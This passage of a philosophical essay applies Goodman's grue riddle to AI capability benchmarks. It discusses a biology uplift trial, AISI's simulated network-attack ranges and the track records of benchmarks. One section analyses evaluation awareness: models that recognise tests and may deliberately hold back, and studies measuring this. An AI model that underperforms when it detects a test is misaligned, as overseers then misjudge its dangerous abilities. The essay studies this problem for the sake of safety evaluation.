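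We call a skill the limiting factor if improving it would raise the chance of success more than an equal improvement in any other skill. Raising *k* by 0.1 adds 0.1*h* to the chance of success, and raising *h* by 0.1 adds 0.1*k*. For the later model, improving execution raises the chance of success 18 times as much as an equal improvement in knowledge. If the users were skilled technicians with an *h* of 0.9, raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise their chance of success from 9% to 81%, and the knowledge test would be an excellent guide to danger. A benchmark can therefore predict danger well for one group of users and badly for another, even with the same model.

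The formula also shows which inferences are at risk. P(success) can never be larger than *k*, so a model with very little knowledge is safe however good the execution becomes. A rule-out inference from a low knowledge score survives a change in *h*, provided that success really requires knowledge from the model. (It may not, if the user can look up the missing facts or give the model a search tool.)

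A developer might notice that models with high scores on the knowledge test have never helped anyone much, and conclude that the next one won't either. This inference is vulnerable because it depends on *h* staying at 0.05, and the test gives no information about *h*.

### Biology

Many biology benchmarks mostly measure *k*. The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench cover factual knowledge and short computer tasks, and leading models have outperformed human experts on some such tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that the CSIS overview summarised. The trial tested whether such results carry over to practical work.

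In the summer of 2025, the 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. They worked without human guidance and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

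Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). Both the researchers and a panel of outside forecasters had expected much higher rates.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
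| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About one in twenty novices completed this work with help from models that had outscored experts on written tests. It would clearly have been wrong to infer from those scores that novices could complete it.

The trial gives weaker evidence about how much the models helped. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The outside forecasts implied a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. The forecasters were certainly wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been right about the relative benefit of a model.

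The group with models also showed signs of partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of this group reached the step. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Poor execution makes gains in knowledge hard to detect as well as less dangerous. Suppose the internet alone gives novices a *k* of 0.6 and a model raises it to 0.9. With *h* at 0.05, success rises from 3% to 4.5%, and a trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *h* at 0.5, success rises by the same ratio, from 30% to 45%, and about 160 people per group would be enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the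 core tasks, because so few people finished.

The limiting factor may have been manual skill, and some of the evidence fits that explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

But the researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on skills that people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants succeeded without any model. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details and recommended the wrong materials, so participants received worse information than the benchmarks suggested they would. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas expert-written benchmark questions are already well posed. The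 limiting factor probably varied from task to task.

This uncertainty makes it hard to predict how much later models would help. If manual skill was the main obstacle, a model that knows more biology will not help novices much, but one that can watch them work and correct them might. If the obstacle was wrong answers or poor questions, ordinary improvements in models, or a few more years of practice using them, could remove it. We can't tell from the trial how close either change is. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended, and most of the work relied on older models.

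Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models, tools and users of mid-2025. A developer who cites it to rule out a danger in a stronger model assumes that whatever held those novices back will also hold back novices who use the stronger model. This assumption is a material postulate in Norton's sense, and the developer would need separate evidence for it.

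### From single exercises to a whole network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on single cybersecurity skills and on a longer simulated attack that needs many of them in sequence. It has used capture-the-flag exercises to test single skills since its early evaluations. For the longer attack, it built a simulated company network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

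The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, and from AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
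| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given in the text |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given in the text |

Scores on single exercises correctly indicated the general direction of progress. They had been rising for years, and the models that scored highest also got furthest in the range. But the scores were little help in predicting when a model would first complete the whole attack. Mythos Preview completed the range and Opus 4.6 never did, even though Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of Cybench and Mythos Preview could hardly score higher.

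Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one independently with probability 0.9. It will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. If the probability per step rises to 0.98, it will complete the attack about 52% of the time. A gain of eight percentage points near the top of an exercise benchmark could easily look like the end of progress, even though the model has gone from rarely completing the attack to completing it about half the time.

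The steps in the real attack probably differ in difficulty. If they were equally difficult and each attempt stopped at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete about 22% of its attempts, and would complete none of ten only about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed none of ten. This is weak evidence that a few particular steps stopped it, and that Mythos Preview had whatever skill they required.

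AISI found a similar ceiling in its own set of single exercises. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too when AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. In the range, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attempts as GPT-5.5. But with only ten attempts each, a gap that large would not be surprising between equally good models (p ≈ 0.37), so the range may not have distinguished them either.

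The test itself may also limit performance, because it caps the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model can use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each single exercise and up to 100 million for the range, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would presumably get further.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer network that comes first, so its skill at attacking industrial equipment was never tested, and AISI did not conclude that it was bad at this. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

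The ranges also leave out the initial break-in, active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Avoiding detection could be the limiting factor there, and a model could complete every attempt at both ranges while being bad at avoiding detection. AISI plans to add active defences, in part because ranges without them will soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

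In biology, a rule-in inference failed first, because good scores on knowledge tests did not lead to success in the laboratory. That error is relatively safe, since it leads developers to take too many precautions. The dangerous error would come next, if developers got used to high-scoring models that do little harm and failed to notice when a model gained the missing skill. In cybersecurity, models gained the missing skill, or at least enough of it for an undefended network, between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which the same company released about two months apart.

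### One kind or several?

The term "dangerous capability" may cover several properties, although the discussion so far has implied that it names only one. If the term is more like "wax", which refers to many different substances, than "bismuth", which refers to a single element, then no benchmark for dangerous capability will be projectible in general, however carefully evaluators build it.

Cyber capability, at least, can reasonably be considered a single ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The index has followed a fairly straight line since early 2025, with the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Such a regular trend would be very unlikely if the tests were unrelated. The general factor in model performance also supports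 this view. Boyd might say that the shared cause is general ability at reasoning, programming and following a long plan, which developers improve in each generation and which helps with almost any attack.

But the index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not independent evidence that results on single exercises predict results on longer attacks. Epoch AI also found that several of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were too close to their ceilings to show the difference between the two models. The gap became clear only when newer, harder tests came out.

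The same analysis contains the best evidence for the opposite view. An attacker must find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that it is unclear how much better it was at finding flaws, since earlier models were already very good at that. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms for the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program that people had already examined with several AI tools. After the model's release, 21 large organisations reported a far larger number of serious flaws than usual, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to help companies look for them, so some of the increase could be due to the extra searching.

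If the two skills can improve at different times, the label "cyber capability" partly mixes them together, and the limiting factor can change from one to the other. Finding flaws may have limited attackers before these models existed, and writing exploits may have limited them until Mythos Preview.

"Dangerous capability" is an even looser category. It groups biological and cyber skills together because people fear the results. The word "poison" similarly groups arsenic and snake venom by what they do to us, but they work in different ways, and nobody expects the antidote for one to work against the other. Regulators have good reason to use such a category, but it doesn't justify expecting a relation between scores and harm in one domain, or for one type of attack, to hold in another.

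It seems more plausible that some narrower capabilities are close enough to being kinds to support limited projections to more capable models. Writing exploits for known flaws is a fairly uniform task, so tests of it might stay informative over several generations of models. Carrying out a complete attack on a defended company combines many skills, any of which could become the limiting factor.

Quine also noticed that a predicate can be projectible while its negation is not, which is a problem for rule-out inferences in particular. Black things and ravens support generalisations, but things that are not black, or not ravens, have almost nothing in common. He allowed exceptions within a narrower group. For example, "male human" and "non-male human" are both projectible.

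Models that can complete an attack all have the skills it requires, but models can fail for different reasons: they may lack knowledge, lose track of the plan, run out of tokens or refuse. "Can't complete an attack" could still be projectible among models that fail for the same reason. Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview both failed to complete Cooling Tower, but that alone would have given an evaluator little basis for predicting what the newer version of Mythos Preview would do.

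## Scores that depend on the model knowing it is tested

A model can also fail a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model could break into a simulated network, but detects that it is being evaluated and holds back. Its low score correctly records what it did, but the model might still break into a real company's network. Several philosophers have answered Goodman's riddle by arguing that we can extend a property from a sample to other cases only if the things in the sample would have had that property even if nobody had examined them. This rule excludes the low score as evidence, because the model held back only in response to being evaluated.

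### Would the emerald still have been grue?

Cooking turns lobsters red, so seeing only red lobsters on plates gives you no reason to expect red lobsters in the sea. In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that the grue induction goes wrong in the same way, since the emeralds we have examined are grue only because we examined them.

Take an emerald *e* that somebody examined before *t* and found to be green. The argument then runs as follows.

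1. If nobody had examined *e*, it would still have been green, because looking at a stone doesn't change its colour.
2. An unexamined green thing is not grue. So if nobody had examined *e*, it would not have been grue.
3. If we know that the things in a sample have a property only because of some further feature, the sample doesn't support extending the property to things without that feature.
4. The emeralds in the sample are grue only because somebody examined them, and the other emeralds lack that feature. The sample therefore doesn't support the claim that the others are grue.

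The third step doesn't block the green induction, since the emeralds would have been green anyway. The first two steps are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, writes them with the arrow □→, read as "if this had been so, that would have been so". With E(*e*) for "someone examines *e* before *t*", they are:

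not-E(*e*) □→ Green(*e*)

not-E(*e*) □→ not-Grue(*e*)

Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, agrees with Jackson about the emeralds but objects that Jackson never explains why knowing such a counterfactual should matter. Schramm argues that the counterfactual is part of the evidence. When we accept that an emerald is green, we accept that it is green whether or not anyone examines it. If we accepted only that it is green while someone is examining it, we would have learned nothing about emeralds that nobody examines.

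Test reports contain the same ambiguity. "This model can't exploit the flaw" implies that it couldn't do so outside the test either, while "this model didn't exploit the flaw when we tested it" leaves open whether it could. Ruling out the ability requires the first statement, but the score directly supports only the second.

Schramm illustrates the point with a paint factory that accidentally makes green paint that will turn blue in 2020, and sells it as "guaranteed grue". His neighbour paints a fence with what he believes is this paint, but Schramm thinks it is ordinary green paint. They agree about the meaning of "grue", the rules of induction and how the fence looks, but disagree about whether the fence is green or grue. Two evaluators can similarly disagree about which property a low score reflects.

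### Known, believed or true

Supporters of this approach differ over whether the counterfactual has to be known, believed or simply true. Jackson holds that the induction fails if we know that the property depends on a special feature of the sample. Schramm asks only whether the observer accepts the counterfactual, and Samir Okasha also makes the induction depend on a person's beliefs. In *Goodman’s Problem and Scientific Methodology*, Godfrey-Smith (2003) asks whether the counterfactual is true. He connects much of the grue problem with confounding and bias, two familiar problems in data analysis. A confounder is a hidden factor, like cooking, that produces a pattern in the sample.

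The difference matters when a model holds back and its evaluator has no idea.

| Version | The induction fails if | Does it fail when the evaluator doesn't know? |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson | The evaluator knows that the result depends on the test | No |
| Schramm, Okasha | The evaluator doesn't accept that the result would be the same outside the test | No, if the evaluator wrongly accepts this |
| Godfrey-Smith | The result does depend on the test | Yes |

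We can use the versions based on knowledge or belief to judge whether the evaluator reasoned sensibly, and the version based on truth to judge whether the conclusion is well supported. If the model were dangerous, the public would care about the second question.

Jackson and Robert Pargetter later added a requirement to deal with emeroses, which are emeralds examined before *t* or roses examined later. The green emeroses in the sample would have been green even if no one had examined them, so the original rule allows the conclusion that all emeroses are green. But without the examination, those emeralds would not have been emeroses. The added requirement is that membership of the group must not depend on the examination either. A product name can have the same problem as "emerose" if it covers both the version that evaluators tested and a differently trained version that the developer released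 afterwards.

Warren has more recently combined these ideas in his own version. The sample must be large enough, and neither the choice of cases nor the way of observing them may change the group or the property. The sampling method must have been able to reach all or nearly all of the group. There must be no outside evidence that the unsampled cases differ, and the observer must not have inferred the premises from an induction that itself fails. If these conditions hold, the induction is reliable whatever anyone believes about them. A person who reasonably believes that they hold is justified in a more personal sense, even if that belief is false.

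The requirement about reach is hard for benchmarks to meet, because evaluators can't sample models that nobody has built yet. Warren suggests that many predictions about distant times and places are not pure inductions, because they also rely on an explanation of why the regularity holds. If he is right, evaluators need such an explanation to extend a benchmark's record to future models. Sober's argument also implies this.

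Neth's *Random Emeralds* expresses independence in terms of probability. In the best case for induction, the sample is random, and an emerald's colour is independent of when someone observes it. Neth argues that this gives us reason, before we see any emeralds, to think it improbable that all of them are grue. If some emeralds were green and some blue, it would be a remarkable coincidence for a random sample to include all the green ones and none of the blue.

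Suppose, as in the earlier example of twenty capability levels, that a benchmark works at levels 1 to 12 and fails at levels 13 to 20. If evaluators checked twelve levels at random, they would have a 1 in 125,970 chance of picking exactly the twelve where it works. But models arrive roughly in order of capability, so real evaluators check the weakest first, and their first twelve checks would all succeed. The argument that grue is improbable because it requires such a coincidence therefore does not apply to benchmarks.

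### Counterfactuals that favour grue

Goodman's defenders can try the same trick on the counterfactuals that he used on the colour words. A believer in grue could reject Jackson's premises and assert the opposite:

not-E(*e*) □→ not-Green(*e*)

not-E(*e*) □→ Grue(*e*)

If we may use our counterfactuals to defend "green", it seems that a believer in grue may defend "grue" in the same way. Warren finds two versions of this objection and thinks both fail.

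The version Warren takes from Adina Roskies is about how we know our counterfactuals are true. Warren replies that the disagreement is now about the physical world. Someone who accepts the rival counterfactuals thinks the colour of a stone depends on whether people look at it, which contradicts what we know of optics and chemistry. We learned those sciences by looking for the best explanation of many observations, not by assuming emeralds are green rather than grue. Using them here is therefore not circular, though Warren concedes that somebody must eventually explain how we know them.

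The other version comes from later work by Dorst. On the usual theory, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. A person who thinks that all grue things look alike might judge that a world where *e* is unexamined and blue is more similar to ours than one where it is unexamined and green. This person agrees with us about every physical fact and disagrees only about similarity.

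Warren answers that such a person has stopped using "similar" and "would" with their usual meanings, and will make false predictions as a result. If *t* is the start of 2020, the believer in grue infers that an emerald first examined in 2021 is blue, then looks at it and sees that it is green. Both sides are assumed to agree about the colours of particular stones, so the prediction fails by the believer's own standards. Speaking a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words doesn't by itself cause such failures, because its speakers can translate our counterfactuals and agree with them.

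The reply to Dorst works equally well for benchmarks, since redefining "similar" won't stop a model from breaking into a network. The reply to Roskies is harder to transfer because it relies on established sciences of what colour depends on, and we have no science of comparable strength for what a model's answers depend on. Evaluators can at least vary how test-like a task appears and see whether the model behaves differently, which gemmologists don't need to do.

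### Models that have something to hold back

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Since a model can't get a score without taking a test, the useful counterfactual is about recognition. If R means that the model recognises the test, its failure is good evidence of inability only if:

not-R □→ the model still fails.

If the model would have succeeded had it not been tested, its failure resembles the grueness of an examined emerald. Both are real, but both depend on the examination, so we can't infer that the model would also fail when nobody is testing it.

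A model that can't exploit a flaw will fail whether or not it recognises the test, because it has no ability to hide. Recognising the test can change the result only for a model that can exploit the flaw. Evaluators could therefore check a dozen weak models, find that recognition never affected their failures, and learn almost nothing about a more capable model.

If both abilities grow as models improve, that is a specific reason to expect the benchmark to stop being valid at some level of capability. But the score becomes misleading only if the model does worse because it recognises the test, and a model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

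### How recognition changes with size and training

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looks for signs of test recognition inside 15 openly available models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It uses a linear probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity. For each layer, the researchers took the average difference in activity between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. They then checked how well this difference separated the two types in 400 other prompts.

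The measure of success was the chance that a probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance from 0.5 grew with model size along a power law, so each doubling of size multiplied the distance by the same factor. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so this trend must eventually flatten.

The trend is also less regular than the title suggests. Qwen models didn't follow it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis, citing earlier reports that Qwen had seen some test data in training. Only one model in the main analysis had more than 27 billion parameters. The study reports the best probe from any layer, and larger models usually have more layers, so some of the growth could come from more chances to find a good probe. A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it, and the study did not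 measure any change in behaviour.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more directly in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* by asking 37 open models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 on the same scale for people in an earlier study. Scores rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, the best model would have to be about thirty times larger to match people.

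Training made more difference than size. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised recognition by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Under the trend just described, the same gain would take a five-fold to nearly 300-fold increase in size. The rate of evaluation awareness also rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run that OpenAI reported with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Evaluators who track only model size could therefore miss a break point, if one exists.

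Some of this recognition is shallow and apparently depends on the prompt looking like a benchmark. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best model's result fell to 0.622, and several of the stronger models did no better than chance.

Larger models may use better clues to recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and give their reasons, then had another model sort the reasons into types.

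| Reasons given | Models below 5 billion parameters | Models near 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, or artificial details such as invented names | over 90% | about 60% |
| Inferring the purpose of the prompt, or remembering a known benchmark | typically under 3% each | about 35% together |

The sorting model agreed with human judges 93% of the time, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and six models is a very small sample. If the shift is real, it creates another projection problem. Evaluators might find that making prompts look more natural removes all signs that small models recognize the test. That would be weak evidence that the change works for large models, which can also infer what a prompt is for.

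### Does recognition change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in several versions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Compliance barely differed between identical prompts, so the wording did affect behaviour. But the results don't show that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them, because emphasising that the situation was real had much the same effect as mentioning a grader.

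The researchers also changed the internal signal directly in one model with 8 billion parameters. Pushing it towards "ordinary use" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by about 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "evaluation" raised the rate by about as much. These effects are the opposite of what most people would expect, and of what happened when the prompt mentioned a grader. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. Awareness of being tested can evidently influence behaviour, but we can't assume that it makes a model look safer.

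They then compared six measures across the models, including recognition, the internal signal and sensitivity to wording. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising evaluations changed their responses to harmful requests less when the wording changed (ρ = −0.79), and this held after adjusting for model size.

That result is mildly reassuring, because the fear is that models that recognise tests will react to them more. The other 14 results are less informative than they look. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be missed more than half the time. The data show that the six measures are not all nearly the same thing, but are compatible with moderate correlations between them.

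### Recognition matters most for low scores

Most people try harder when they know they are sitting an exam, and exams still measure what they know. A model that recognises a test might also try harder, particularly if its training rewarded high scores on similar tasks. Its score would then overstate what it does in ordinary use, which is a safe error for a developer trying to rule out a danger.

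The studies above also measured recognition, internal signals and compliance with harmful requests. None of them found a model concealing a skill. A model's awareness of a test does not prove that it underperformed.

But refusals can lower a capability score even without any intent to hide ability, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested on hazardous knowledge. If a model refuses more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation, its score will fall even though its knowledge hasn't changed. A developer can reduce this problem by testing a version that doesn't refuse, though that version might still recognise the test.

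The risk depends on recognition and reaction together. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. A model without the skill always scores low, and a model with it scores low 5% of the time by bad luck. A model that holds back always scores low. If *r* is the chance that a capable model recognises the test and *u* the chance that it then holds back, it scores low with probability:

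0.05 + 0.95*ru*.

| Recognises the test, *r* | Then holds back, *u* | Capable model scores low | Low scorer has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 48% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Even frequent recognition is harmless if the model never holds back. If the model holds back half the time, raising recognition from 10% to 90% makes a low-scoring model more than four times as likely to have the skill. In the last row, the test provides no information, so the evaluator's estimate stays at the original 20%.

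In every row, a high score would show that the model has the skill, because a model can't get a high score by holding back. It might get one by cheating, but that is a different problem. Evaluation awareness therefore threatens rule-out inferences much more than rule-in inferences. Present evidence doesn't justify discarding low scores altogether, but a developer who relies on one needs some evidence that *u* is small for the model in question, and can't get that evidence from models that lacked the skill.

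### Failures that don't depend on observation

The independence account explains why a score that depends on recognition is poor evidence, but many benchmarks fail for other reasons. A score at a benchmark's ceiling, for example, is uninformative even if the model would have got the same score without recognising the test.

Limiting skills don't depend on observation either. The novices who failed in the 2025 laboratory trial would presumably have failed even if nobody had recorded the results. Jackson's counterfactual is true of them, so his rule permits the prediction that novices with the next model will fail too. That prediction could still be wrong if the next model gives much better practical help.

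Warren's version does better because it blocks an induction when there is outside evidence that the new cases differ. An evaluator who knew that the next model could watch people work and correct their mistakes would have such evidence. But the condition applies only once someone has this evidence, and it gives no guidance on which skills to look for. An evaluator could prove that a model ignores every sign of a test and still be wrong about its successor.

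## What a track record of past benchmarks is worth

Evaluators can't examine future models, but they can look at how earlier benchmarks fared as models improved. Goodman's own answer to his riddle, in the fourth chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, also relies on the past, but he looks at how often people have made predictions with a word. But people can make many predictions with a benchmark while having very little evidence to support them.

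### How entrenchment breaks a tie

In Goodman's terms, people project a hypothesis when they adopt it after finding some of its instances true but before checking the rest. A gemmologist who has seen only green emeralds and expects the next one to be green is projecting "all emeralds are green".

Goodman first sets aside hypotheses that are unsupported, violated or exhausted. A hypothesis is supported if it has positive instances, violated if it has a negative one, and exhausted if no unexamined instances remain, since then there is nothing left to predict. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

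Goodman chooses between the two hypotheses by comparing the histories of their predicates. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected it. Dorst points out that the class of things a word picks out becomes entrenched, rather than the word itself, so French speakers' predictions using "vert" count towards the entrenchment of "green". When two hypotheses conflict, one overrides the other if one of its predicates is much better entrenched than its counterpart and the other is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart. Both hypotheses here have "emerald" as their first predicate, and "green" has a far longer history of projection than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

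The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Goodman's definitions of the possible results, which come to this:

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Projectible | Supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every conflicting hypothesis is overridden |
| Unprojectible | Unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden |
| Nonprojectible | It and a conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden |

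Constant validity and the break hypothesis probably belong in the last row. Test designers have long projected "this test measures ability", but people also routinely project limits, as engineers do for springs and doctors do for drug doses. "Works up to a point" is much better entrenched than "grue", so Goodman's rule gives a developer no clear reason to prefer constant validity.

### Is custom a good enough reason?

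Philosophers attacked the theory early. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, offered two kinds of counterexample, one against the whole theory and one against parts it can't do without. He later argued that nobody can make clear when two hypotheses conflict, so we can't tell when one overrides another. Creath, in *A Query on Entrenchment*, granted that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously against repeated attacks, but saw an obstacle to applying it.

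A more common complaint is that entrenchment protects whatever happens to be customary. If our ancestors had projected "grue", the theory would apparently favour "grue".

Goodman replied first that entrenchment differs from familiarity. A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older word that it derives from or that applies to the same things, and a hypothesis with an unfamiliar predicate is rejected only if it conflicts with a better entrenched rival. He also denied that people had been lucky enough to pick predicates that were already right. In his view, the practice of projecting those predicates made them right.

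Goodman thought his rivals relied on custom too. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a single picture can represent all the instances of a projectible predicate. One patch of green paint can represent everything green, but representing everything grue seems to require a green patch and a blue one. Goodman replied that a painter could represent grue things with black and white cross-hatching. If Barker and Achinstein objected that people don't normally represent colours this way, they would be appealing to custom themselves.

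*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* treats describing good inductive practice as the only justification available. But *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of "Valid Induction"* (2018) argues that psychologists could not solve the riddle by finding out which classes people prefer to project, because Goodman's definition must preserve actual inductive practice as far as possible. Psychology can help with the adjustments but can't replace the history of past projections. By the same reasoning, a survey of which benchmarks evaluators trust would not replace a record of the predictions they had made with those benchmarks.

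Even with such a record, Goodman's second reply is hard to accept for benchmarks. Every developer could project "this benchmark tracks danger" for twenty years, and a low-scoring model could still break into a bank. Goodman could answer that the break-in would violate the hypothesis, but developers need to find out before the break-in whether the hypothesis is false.

Dorst has a deeper objection, which applies Goodman's method to Goodman's own solution. Every use of "green" so far came before *t* and fits the class of grue things as well as the class of green things, so it isn't obvious which class has become entrenched. Similarly, evaluators have only called benchmarks valid for models they could check. Their practice is equally consistent with projecting "valid" and with projecting "valid up to level 12".

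### What "this benchmark tracks danger" has behind it

Suppose a developer uses a benchmark to rule out a danger in ten successive models but never observes the criterion, the outcome the benchmark is meant to predict. On Goodman's theory, each of these ten projections adds to the benchmark's entrenchment, even though nobody has looked for a violation. A useful track record therefore counts only the predictions that someone later checked.

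The absence of disasters is a poor substitute for checking whether past benchmark results were right. Perhaps no capable attacker tried to use the model, or an attack succeeded and the victim never traced it to an AI. Developers also add safeguards to the models they consider most dangerous, which makes it harder to observe what those models could have done without the safeguards.

There are few proper checks of whether a benchmark's validity held from one generation of models to the next. In cybersecurity, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Mythos Preview through its 32-step simulated network. In biology, the 2025 laboratory trial let participants use several companies' models and reported on them together. That gives one observation of laboratory success for the period, and at least two are needed to show whether its relation to test scores changed between generations.

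Even a perfect record establishes little if it is short. Suppose a benchmark has the same unknown chance of failing at each new generation of AI systems, independently of the others. If it has survived *n* generations, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Generations checked, all without a failure | Highest chance of failure at the next one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
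| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |

If developers released two generations a year, collecting 59 generations would take about thirty years, and few benchmarks last three years. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and concluded eighteen months later that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

The models are not independent trials either. Those from one company usually share training data, methods and engineers, and companies imitate one another. Suppose that a benchmark overstates or understates each of twelve models by some amount, and that these errors correlate at 0.8 between any two models. For estimating the average error, the twelve models are worth

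12 / (1 + 11 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. A hundred such models are worth hardly any more, because the result can never exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

This is compatible with Sober's point that past cases support the next one only if they are correlated with it. The correlation helps if the next model is built in much the same way as the last twelve. But if the developer changes the training method, as several did when they introduced reasoning models, the record amounts to roughly one observation of the old method and none of the new one.

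### Borrowing support from other benchmarks

A new benchmark has no record, but Goodman suggested how a hypothesis can get support from elsewhere. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each bag contains only one colour, red in some bags and blue in others. If they then draw one red marble from an unopened bag in the same stack, they can reasonably expect the rest of that bag to be red.

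By itself, the single red marble would be weak evidence that all the marbles in this bag are red. It is much stronger evidence when combined with the generalisation that every bagful in this stack is uniform in colour. Goodman calls this generalisation an overhypothesis, meaning one about whole classes, here bagfuls, that supports a hypothesis about the members of one class.

Goodman's earlier example of the objects on a desk showed how easy it is to invent such wider generalisations. In the fourth chapter he chooses between them by requiring the overhypothesis to be projectible too. People have long made predictions about materials, but not about classes of things that are either of one material or on a desk.

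For a new cyber benchmark, the overhypothesis might be "the validity of this type of benchmark usually carries over to the next generation of models". To support it, evaluators would need to follow many benchmarks over several generations and observe the criterion in each one. An overall success rate would not be enough. Comparing two imaginary records, each covering ten benchmarks over four generations, shows why.

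| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A, five benchmarks | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| Record A, the other five | not valid | not valid | not valid | not valid |
| Record B, all ten benchmarks | valid | valid | not valid | not valid |

In both records, half of the forty checks found the benchmark valid. If a new benchmark of the same type has been valid for two generations, an evaluator with record A should expect it to be valid for the third, while one with record B should expect it to be invalid. An overhypothesis can therefore count for or against projecting a benchmark's clean record.

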